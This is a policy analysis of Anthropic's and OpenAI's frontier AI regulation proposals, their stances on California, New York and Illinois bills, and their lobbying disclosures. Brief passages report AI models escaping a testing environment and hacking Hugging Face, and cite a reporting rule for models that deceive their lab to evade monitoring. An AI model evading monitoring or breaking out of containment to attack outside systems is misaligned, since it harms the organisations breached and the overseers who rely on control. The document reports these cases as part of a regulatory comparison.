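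Anthropic's position on lawsuits is more definite than OpenAI's. Under Anthropic's proposal, following the federal rules would not give a developer immunity under state law, or even a presumption that it had behaved properly. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", which leaves room for narrower legal protection, perhaps for a lab that had completed a CAISI evaluation. OpenAI also writes about accountability for "severe harms" without defining them, and Khan notes that liability normally depends on how carefully a company behaved as well as how much damage it did.

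Amodei favored holding AI companies responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", in a November 30 passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic would still let victims sue, but its chief executive prefers a negligence standard, which is easier on developers than strict liability.

OpenAI calls its approach to the states "reverse federalism". States work out the rules first, Congress copies and extends them, and the federal law then overrides state laws on the same frontier safety risks. States could still legislate on other subjects, such as child protection and the environmental effects of data centres. The difficulty is that Congress can cancel a state law in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests meant to replace it. OpenAI wants state laws overridden with the federal framework "in place", which a court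 could take to mean either that Congress had passed the framework or that it was working. Khan also expects years of litigation over what counts as the same risk.

Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in its framework. This condition is weaker than it sounds, because the strongest measure, the power to block models, is optional in the framework. Anthropic could therefore accept or reject a bill without blocking power and claim consistency either way. Anthropic is clearer about the limits of preemption. Federal law would displace state law only on functions that Congress had expressly taken over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and courts would resolve doubts in the states' favour. In his November essay, Amodei goes somewhat further, asking that states be free to exceed any federal law in most areas.

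### Open-weight models and internal use

Neither plan has a section on open-weight models, even though several rules in each assume that the developer keeps control of the model. Anthropic's most drastic remedy, restricting a model already in use, would not work on one that people had downloaded. Khan observes that incident reports are also less useful for open-weight models, because the developer can't see what people do with their copies.

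The testing rules could be harder on open-weight developers than on their competitors. Both plans would judge a model together with its safeguards. A company that runs its model on its own servers can count misuse filters and account bans as safeguards, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its protections. An evaluator could reasonably conclude that the open-weight model is riskier. That might be correct, and it would also suit Anthropic and OpenAI, which mostly sell access to models they host. Congress would have to decide openly how to treat open-weight releases, and neither company has proposed wording for this.

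The larger omission is internal use, because OpenAI's proposal ties compulsory government evaluation to public release. In the example above, the lab's employees had the model for three months before anyone else did. They might have used it to write code, run experiments or train its successor. Thieves could have stolen it, or it could have interfered with the company's systems. OpenAI calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, potentially "the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade". Yet under its proposal, a model may do much of that work before the compulsory evaluation.

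Both companies propose partial remedies. OpenAI would have certified assessors periodically examine powerful models in internal use, but it doesn't specify how often. Anthropic would have a lab include an internal model in its six-monthly risk report if the model was "substantially riskier" than those the lab already offered. A model finished just after one report could therefore be in use for almost six months before the next. Anthropic's incident rules are more specific. For example, a lab would have 15 days to report that a model had deceived it to escape monitoring, if this happened outside a test and materially increased the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's reporting duty covers "deployed models", and it's unclear whether that includes models used only by employees.

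### Who would write the tests

Many of the tests these plans depend on don't exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and OpenAI wants CAISI to develop methods with the developers and others, using figures the developers supply. Khan sees this as the most lasting influence the labs could gain, because whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. She would still include the labs, which employ most of the experts, but wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final decision.

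OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems on government devices unless the systems have undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A lab with an existing testing agreement could meet that condition sooner than a newcomer or a foreign open-weight developer. OpenAI advertises that it was among the first companies to sign such an agreement with CAISI. The rule could protect the government from unsafe software and also give early signatories an advantage in selling to it.

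On chip exports, OpenAI takes Anthropic's side against Nvidia and asks for tighter controls.

### The argument over capability limits

By the autumn, both companies had shifted their focus from testing individual models to the speed of the whole field. In September, Amodei called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside labs, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. Anthropic would also voluntarily wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

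Hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. They pointed to perplexity as a measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended on November 22.

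Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. If p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss

Lower numbers are better. Labs calculate the figure after pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own unpublished code, and models began solving open mathematical problems once that loss reached about 0.76. Those losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. GPT-3.5 was roughly as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments at each prediction.

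Pachocki wants "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", to apply until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. Under a limit based on perplexity, labs would agree not to build models whose loss is below a set level. Loss is an attractive measure because it has tracked progress for years, while models have become too capable for many other tests.

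Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that loss would make a poor limit by itself. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers and teaches it much of what makes it useful.

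*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A limit set at GPT-4o's pretraining loss would have allowed the whole 22-point improvement.

The choice of measure could therefore favour one developer's methods over another's. A lab that needed larger or better pretraining for its next advance would have to stop at the limit, while a competitor that was better at reinforcement learning could continue. Kaplan warns that labs would shift effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous path.

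OpenAI made large gains from reinforcement learning with o3, so a limit on pretraining might suit it. But Anthropic uses reinforcement learning too, and Pachocki wants other measurements alongside perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself named this weakness. These are reasons to doubt that OpenAI designed the measure to hold back Anthropic.

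Another problem is that each lab measures loss on its own private code. Two equally capable models would get different results if one company's code was more repetitive and therefore easier to predict. A limit would also give labs an incentive to choose difficult test material, since a higher loss would make their models look further from the limit. Larsen and colleagues add that a lab could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and it could stay within the limit because it would be bad at predicting ordinary text. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing and could be part of a stronger scheme.

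Anthropic's preferred measures deserve the same scrutiny. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs divide their computing power. These measures are more closely related to the danger that both companies describe. But a cap on AI's share of research would most restrict the lab that had automated the most, and a cap on computing power would most restrict the lab with the most. Anthropic already collects these figures and has begun working with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring both would burden it less than a rival starting from nothing.

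Some critics think neither company is offering much of a limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a brief comment on the OpenAI essay, Downes (2026) calls the essay's two principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's positions on liability and broad preemption, but considers even the best safety standards Anthropic has in mind "woefully inadequate". Downes's complaint is strongest if the labs decide for themselves when safeguards are good enough to raise a limit. The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier or government overseer in the Altman and Brockman essay, whereas Kaplan's reply includes embedded evaluators.

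OpenAI had taken a different position in June, when it wrote that democratic processes, rather than any single company or interest group, should decide the pace of AI. A private agreement among labs would not meet that standard, and it could also violate antitrust law because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. Congress could solve both problems by setting the limits itself, but it would need a measure that government inspectors could check on every lab's models.

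## Checking what labs say against what they did on state bills

Congress hasn't voted on either company's plan, so nobody can yet see how Anthropic and OpenAI behave when a strict federal law is about to pass. State bills offer better evidence because the labs have had to take sides on them, sometimes in signed letters that name the clauses they disliked. Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and Illinois have considered several bills aimed at the largest AI developers.

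For each lab and each bill, it helps to record the lab's position while the outcome was open, the amendments it sought, its position on the final text, and how it described the bill after passage. These often don't match. A lab might oppose a bill in June, persuade the sponsor to cut the fines in August, and praise the new law in October. Someone who read only the October press release would think the lab had supported the bill all along.

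A lab deserves the most credit for supporting a bill while it could still fail, because its support can help create a law it will have to obey and annoys the rest of the industry. Once a bill is certain to pass, an endorsement brings the lab good publicity but doesn't affect the outcome. Requests for amendments are harder to judge, because a lab can say it is improving the bill whether it wants to fix a badly drafted clause or remove a regulator's powers. The only way to tell is to read the requests themselves.

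### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed strong cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. Before putting it to use, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

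The strictest clause barred a developer from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. It therefore covered models used only by a lab's own employees, for which OpenAI's 2026 federal plan does not require government evaluation. Developers would also have needed an independent audit every year from 2026 and had 72 hours to report a safety incident. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would be $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones.

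Some of this was milder than Wiener's original version, and Anthropic was one of the companies that asked for changes. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised support if Wiener made every change on its list, and said it "may or may not" support the bill if he made only some.

Anthropic mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, in which the state sues a lab over poor precautions before anything has gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It wanted each large developer to design and publish its own safety plan. Under this approach, the state would mostly punish developers for having no plan, ignoring it or lying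 about it. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer was liable.

Wiener made many of the changes in August. The outcomes below come from the final text and from *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Nathan Calvin wrote for a group that supported the bill.

| What Anthropic asked for | Whether it got it |
|---|---|
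| Abolish the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Partly. An existing state agency took over its main duties, under a nine-member board |
| Restrict enforcement before harm | Mostly. Fines required harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could still seek a court order earlier |
| Make the quality of a safety plan relevant to liability | Yes |
| Remove the threat of perjury charges | Yes |
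| Remove rules on uniform prices for computing power and models | Yes |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | No |
| Allow 15 days, instead of 72 hours, to report incidents | No |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Mostly no |

Wiener also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in injury law. A developer would have had to act as a sensible developer would, but would not have had to vouch for the result. Anthropic does not deserve all the credit or blame for the amendments, because Wiener said they addressed concerns from Anthropic "and many others in the industry", according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*.

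On August 21, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024). He believed that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added that Anthropic was not certain, and he never asked Newsom to sign it. The endorsement was lukewarm, but Amodei sent it a week before the final votes, to the person who could veto the bill, after Anthropic had gotten only part of what it asked for. The bill also imposed duties that Anthropic would have preferred to avoid. For these reasons, the letter is better evidence of support than a warmer statement about an easier bill would be.

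OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener the same day in a letter headed "OPPOSE". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, which federal agencies understand better than a state does. He said a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and might drive companies out of California, and that states could keep to narrower subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

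Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That's mostly fair. Kwon objected to California enforcing the safety protocols, but he didn't say what was wrong with the protocols, the audits or the shutdown requirement. He also didn't request any amendments, so Wiener could have satisfied him only by dropping the bill.

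The two August letters reach different conclusions but share some reasoning. Amodei also thought that these risks might in theory belong with the federal government, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. The companies disagreed about what to do while Congress did nothing. OpenAI's position was compatible with Sam Altman's 2023 request for a federal licensing agency and independent audits, but it meant opposing the one bill close to passage that would have made audits compulsory. Amodei's guess was the better one, since Congress still hasn't passed a substitute more than two years later.

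Other companies objected to the bill's contents. Meta complained in June of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The final text addressed part of this complaint by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. But the developer also had to consider what other people might do with modified copies, which is the usual difficulty for open-weight models.

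Google warned that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, quoted in CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener on August 2 that the bill would put "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in front of a competitive industry. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter from the start-up incubator Y Combinator warning that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener disputed this. The claim rested on a clause that would have punished developers for lying to the state under penalty of perjury, which he removed in August. Few start-ups would have met the $100 million threshold, but many build on free models from companies that would have.

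Among the heads of large developers who had not asked for changes, only Elon Musk backed the bill. On August 26, two days before the Assembly's vote, he wrote that it was "a tough call" but that California "should probably pass" the bill, according to Fortune (2024). His company, xAI, was training large models and stood to face the same duties as OpenAI. Musk had quarrelled with OpenAI and may have enjoyed opposing it, but the timing and the likely cost to xAI both make his support more credible.

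Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, as OpenAI wanted, but his stated reasons were not the ones in OpenAI's letter. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill singled out the largest models, which might give people "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised ones turned out to be as dangerous. He did not accept OpenAI's main argument, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

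### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and other experts to recommend a better approach, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their advice. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The bill also protects employees who assess these risks if they report a serious danger.

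SB 53 has no ban on releasing a dangerous model, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audit. Newsom's main public complaint about SB 1047 was that it judged models by their size, yet he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. The threshold probably mattered less to him than the duties attached to it.

Lawmakers weakened the bill further as it went through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists more than a dozen changes made to meet opponents' concerns. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, set a revenue threshold of $100 million, and allowed fines of up to $10 million. The maximum fine fell to $1 million, about ten minutes' revenue for a lab that takes in $50 billion a year. Developers would send their assessments of the risks from internal use to a state office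 in confidence.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the last of these amendments and before the final vote. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* identified Anthropic as the first large AI company to endorse the bill. The bill had good prospects of becoming law because it had passed the state Senate 37 to 0 and followed advice that Newsom had commissioned. But this wasn't certain, since Newsom had vetoed its predecessor after large majorities passed it, and several trade associations were still asking for changes or opposing the bill outright.

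The timing of the endorsement counts more in Anthropic's favour than the burden the company accepted. Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed. They also look a lot like its own July 2024 proposal: a safety plan of the developer's choosing, penalties for dishonesty, 15 days to report an incident, and no whistleblower rights for contractors. The main part of that proposal left out was the link between liability for a catastrophe and the quality of the plan. Anthropic named three areas for improvement, including more detail about companies' tests, but didn't ask legislators to restore the audits. In December it became the first major lab to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), as one would expect if it had few changes left to make.

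OpenAI was less direct. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on August 11, while SB 53 was before the Assembly. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), does not name the bill. Lehane proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signs a similar code, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI, or makes a safety agreement with a federal agency.

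OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, and it had already committed to letting CAISI, the federal testing office, evaluate its models. Under Lehane's proposal, it could have complied with California's law without doing anything more. His argument about duplication was reasonable, since the European code covers similar ground and federal experts can run tests involving secret information. But either the code or a federal testing agreement would have been enough alone, so a developer could have avoided a law meant entirely to make developers publish information by signing a testing agreement that didn't require it to publish any.

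Legislators did not adopt that idea as Lehane proposed it, although SB 53 lets a state office designate federal rules that meet certain conditions. The committee's summary of the bill's supporters on September 11 names one frontier developer, Anthropic.

### The subpoenas

While SB 53 was pending, OpenAI also used its lawyers against some of the people working on it. Calvin had by then become general counsel of Encode, an AI safety group that co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI subpoenaed him over his work on the bill, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and a court can penalize someone for ignoring it.

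OpenAI attributed the subpoena to Musk's lawsuit over its plan to restructure. Encode had filed a brief in that case opposing the restructuring, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was behind its critics and whether Musk was paying them. Calvin gave a different account in October 2025. He said a sheriff's deputy had brought the subpoena to his home, that it demanded his private messages about SB 53 with legislators and former OpenAI employees, and that Musk did not fund Encode. Several other nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring also reported receiving subpoenas.

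A company in a lawsuit is entitled to ask whether its opponent is secretly funding supposedly independent groups. That would explain why OpenAI asked about Encode's donors and any contact with Musk, but it doesn't explain well why OpenAI demanded messages about a state transparency bill. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small group that must hire lawyers to protect its conversations with legislators has less time and money to work on the bill. A lab's list of supported legislation doesn't show such demands or their effects, which is one reason to look beyond endorsements.

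### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it on the California model. The rewrite removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had tried to lengthen in SB 1047.

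Calvin told Politico that OpenAI was largely responsible for the weakening, because it had pressed Hochul to match California's law. He is an opponent of OpenAI and a party to these fights, and Encode has republished the article on its website. But Lehane supported much of his account, telling Politico that OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping both states' laws through their governors, whom he called "incredibly important". A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one company had engineered his decisions, and Hochul's office did not reply. Calvin and Lehane differ over whether OpenAI's influence made the New York law weaker or merely more consistent with California's, but by the numbers the law became both.

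The industry's dispute with the Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, continued after this result. Leading the Future spent heavily to keep him out of Congress.

### Reverse federalism and the Illinois bills

By the spring of 2026, OpenAI was calling its state work "reverse federalism", an idea it included in its federal plan that June. Lehane told Politico that he wanted a "critical mass" of states to copy one another, which would create a national standard in practice even if Congress never acted.

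He modelled the plan on what happened with data privacy. After Congress failed to pass a privacy law, technology lobbyists persuaded many states to pass laws that were nearly identical to one another. Privacy advocates thought these laws gave too much away, particularly because people could not sue companies for breaking them. Lehane said that the AI version would be relatively strong, partly because the public needed reasons to trust the technology.

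Politico also quoted him on why OpenAI was helping to write state laws. He thought California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate, so the question was not whether there would be rules. "It was what kind," he said. That is a sensible view for a lobbyist, but it makes OpenAI's support for those laws weaker evidence that the company wants regulation. A company that expects a law anyway will back the mildest version likely to pass, whether or not it wants one.

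If California's law is weak and every other state copies it, the whole country gets a weak standard. Copying can also raise the standard, if one state adds a stronger duty and the others follow. OpenAI had a chance in Illinois to show which outcome it preferred, and it took two rather different positions within two months.

In April, Illinois legislators were considering bills on liability for catastrophes caused by AI. OpenAI favoured limiting developers' liability, and Anthropic opposed the limit. The activist campaign page *Bleeding the Future* (QuitGPT) describes the episode as an attempt to secure "legal immunity" in case AI kills hundreds or thousands of people. That is an opponent's description, and the value of such a limit depends on its conditions, such as whether a reckless developer would lose its protection. But Anthropic's position was consistent with its 2024 letters, in which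 it wanted to rely mainly on the threat of liability. OpenAI took its position only two months before it told Congress that it opposed "blanket safe harbors".

Then in May, before the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315, OpenAI endorsed it. The bill includes the transparency and reporting duties found in the California and New York laws, and adds compulsory audits by outside firms. OpenAI could easily have asked for a copy of the California law, without audits, and Calvin had expected it to. He told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised, and that OpenAI's earlier conduct had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard", whereas Illinois looked more like "a deliberate reset". His praise is more credible than an ally's would be, because OpenAI had subpoenaed him the year before.

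California's legislators had removed the audit provision from SB 53 to satisfy opponents. OpenAI's support for SB 315 is therefore the strongest item in its record on state bills, because before the outcome was settled, it backed a stricter rule that would apply to itself.

### OpenAI's statement of September 9, 2026

Lehane restated OpenAI's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, as well as independent audits in a pending Massachusetts bill. He also endorsed four more California bills and called for mandatory federal safety requirements.

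The claim that OpenAI "has supported" these bills is true of SB 315 in the ordinary sense. It needs a good deal of explanation for SB 53, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked for a way around the requirements of a bill like SB 53, and the committee's summary a month later did not list the company among the supporters. Calvin and Lehane both say OpenAI worked to change the RAISE Act through the governor. OpenAI could fairly say that it supports SB 53 and the RAISE Act as they now stand, and Politico found that they largely reflect its preferences. But a reader in a hurry would take "has supported" to mean that OpenAI helped pass them against opposition, which is a different claim.

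Anthropic (2026) similarly wrote in July that it had "supported newly passed laws in several states" requiring transparency, without saying which laws or when it supported them. Its endorsement of SB 53 fits the description, since it came before the final vote. For any other state, a reader would need to find the date of Anthropic's support before giving it the same credit.

The four new bills differ in how much they would ask of OpenAI.

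| Bill | What it would do, as Lehane describes it | Who would bear the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks | The organisations |
| AB 1405 | Set registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors | The auditors |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, audits, parental controls and content safeguards for companion chatbots that children use | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI |
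| AB 1864 | Make gene-synthesis firms and equipment makers follow federal screening standards | Those firms |

Three of the four bills would thus place their main duties on someone other than OpenAI. They may still be good laws. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop a biological attack whether or not AI helped to plan it, and audits mean little if anyone can call themselves an auditor. But OpenAI gave up little by endorsing these bills. Its support for SB 1119 is more informative, although OpenAI noted that ChatGPT already has many of the bill's protections for teenagers. OpenAI (2026) had sent Newsom a letter supporting that bill on August 28.

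All four bills had passed the legislature by September 9 and were waiting for Newsom's decision. Support announced this late could still matter, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 at the same stage and Lehane regards the governor's office as where these decisions are finally made.

### Why OpenAI changed its mind

Lehane wrote of the four newer bills, "Some of these bills we did not endorse in the past", but did not say which. He said OpenAI had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". He did not give that explanation for SB 53 or the RAISE Act, where OpenAI's position had also changed.

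The reason is plausible. OpenAI had found that its AI agents could do some research tasks that take skilled people several days, and its chief scientist was calling for "extreme caution". A company that believed this would want more safeguards than it had wanted in 2024. Anthropic has also moved toward supporting stricter regulation. In July 2024 it wanted to scrap a proposed regulator and limit enforcement before harm occurred. By July 2026 it was arguing that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should be able to block dangerous models. It is easier to believe that advances in AI explain Anthropic's change, because Amodei had told Newsom in 2024 that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. OpenAI's letter of the same day gave no conditions under which it would accept state regulation of frontier models.

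Another explanation is OpenAI's own accidents. In August it asked California for more regulation after a series of security incidents, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its models had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Priya Nair, writing for the trade site Forkast, says the episode clearly hastened OpenAI's move towards regulation. One rule OpenAI requested closely matches the Hugging Face incident. It would require a developer to promptly notify any organisation whose security its models had breached during development or testing.

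The two explanations overlap, because a model that can break into another company is also evidence of a jump in capabilities. But if OpenAI mainly wanted to repair its reputation, its interest in new rules should fade as people forget the incident. If it was worried about the models, it should keep asking for rules as they improve.

Politics could also explain the change. Lehane had said in May, before the September statement, that states would regulate with or without OpenAI and that sound rules might reduce public hostility to AI. Neither point concerned a particular model. Attempts to have Congress override state laws had also stalled, which made opposing every state bill less promising. This explanation fits the long sequence from the SB 1047 letter to reverse federalism better than a sudden jump in capabilities does. It fits the Illinois audits less well, because a company trying only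 to limit the damage would have asked for the California version.

A fourth possibility, for which there's less evidence, is that OpenAI wanted to burden its competitors. Lehane asked that frontier rules apply only to a handful of wealthy labs, which would spare start-ups, and he argued against using the rules to restrict open-weight models.

OpenAI may have had all of these reasons, and its employees may disagree about which mattered most. The timing of its actions is clearer. Until spring 2026 it opposed or helped soften the main state bills on frontier AI, and since May it has backed some stricter ones.

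### Positions by company

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and that Anthropic and Musk cautiously supported it. Google, Meta and xAI made fewer public statements about the later bills. A dash in the table means that the company has no clear public position on record. The company may not be neutral, because large companies often leave opposition to their trade associations.

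| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | Sought large changes, then gave qualified approval before the final votes | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Musk backed it before the final votes |
| SB 53, California, 2025 (law) | Endorsed before the final vote | Proposed an alternative way to comply; later said it "has supported" the law | – | – | – |
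| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 (law, weakened) | Later claimed support for several state transparency laws, unnamed | Pressed the governor to match California; later said it "has supported" the law | – | – | – |
| Liability bills, Illinois, April 2026 | Opposed limiting developers' liability | Favoured limiting it | – | – | – |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 (with audits) | – | Endorsed before passage | – | – | – |
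| SB 813, AB 1405, SB 1119 and AB 1864, California, 2026 | – | Endorsed, some after reconsidering, before the governor's decision | – | – | – |

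## Checking what labs ask of Congress, the White House and Brussels

The labs state their positions on California bills in signed letters, but they make most of their requests to Washington in private. The main public record of those requests is a form that each company files every three months, which is useful but easy to read too much into.

### What a lobbying report contains

A company with its own lobbyists must register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying the federal government. It must then report its spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000, by the 20th of the month after each quarter. According to the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, the company also lists the issues and bills it lobbied on, the names of its lobbyists, and whether they contacted the House, the Senate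 or particular agencies.

The form has no box for which side the company took, what wording it suggested or which official it met. A chief executive's name usually won't appear either, because the law counts someone as a lobbyist only if they make more than one contact with a covered official and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Sam Altman could spend a day with senators without counting as a lobbyist, although OpenAI would have to include the cost of his trip in the lobbying total it reports.

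The reported total can also leave out advertising. If a company plans a campaign urging people to call their representatives, it must count the cost of planning it, but under the Act's own definitions it can leave out what it pays for advertising space. Companies may use tax-law definitions instead, but those that do cannot subtract spending on state lobbying or appeals to the public. Two companies that did the same things could therefore report different sums. Boxes A, B and C on the form show which accounting method a company used, and they're worth checking before comparing totals.

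A more common mistake is to count the same money twice. A company's report should already include what it paid outside lobbying firms and the lobbying share of its trade association dues, but the outside firms also report those fees. Suppose a lab spends $1.2 million in a quarter, including $300,000 on an outside firm. Adding the two reports gives $1.5 million, which is $300,000 too much. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* avoids this by using the larger of an organisation's own reported figure and its outside firms' fees for each year.

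The labs also differ in how much detail they give. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists twelve bills by number, several of them about chip exports or military AI. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists none. One of its entries reads, in full, "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". Under the official guidance, the public should be able to learn the specific issue from an entry, and even a bill number alone is inadequate. OpenAI's entries fall well short of this standard. Anthropic's are better, but "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence" adds little detail when the whole bill is about AI.

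Even a detailed lobbying entry doesn't show what a company wanted from a bill. Anthropic lobbied on the GUARD Act, a Senate bill meant to keep AI companions away from children, but the entry would look the same whether Anthropic wanted to pass the bill, kill it or change a definition. Meta disclosed lobbying on children's online safety in the spring of 2026. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) alleges that Meta was trying to add legal immunity for the industry to the Kids Online Safety Act. Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics, and Meta might describe the episode differently, but the form doesn't show whether the allegation is true.

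### What the companies spent in 2026

The most complete company-by-company figures are for April to June 2026. The table compares Issue One's count with the one in Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Company | Axios | Issue One |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Google (Axios) or Alphabet (Issue One) | $3.57 million | $5.3 million |
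| Microsoft | $2.69 million | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | – | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

The gap for Google probably comes from counting other Alphabet companies or outside firms' fees. Issue One gives the period for its $41.8 million grand total as April to June in its subtitle but January to June in its text. The text must be right, since $41.8 million comes to about $230,000 a day only over six months.

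Anthropic reported spending $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of the year and OpenAI $2.22 million, while Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Anthropic's spending had nearly tripled in a year.

None of these counts includes Andreessen Horowitz, which files its own reports under the name AH Capital Management.

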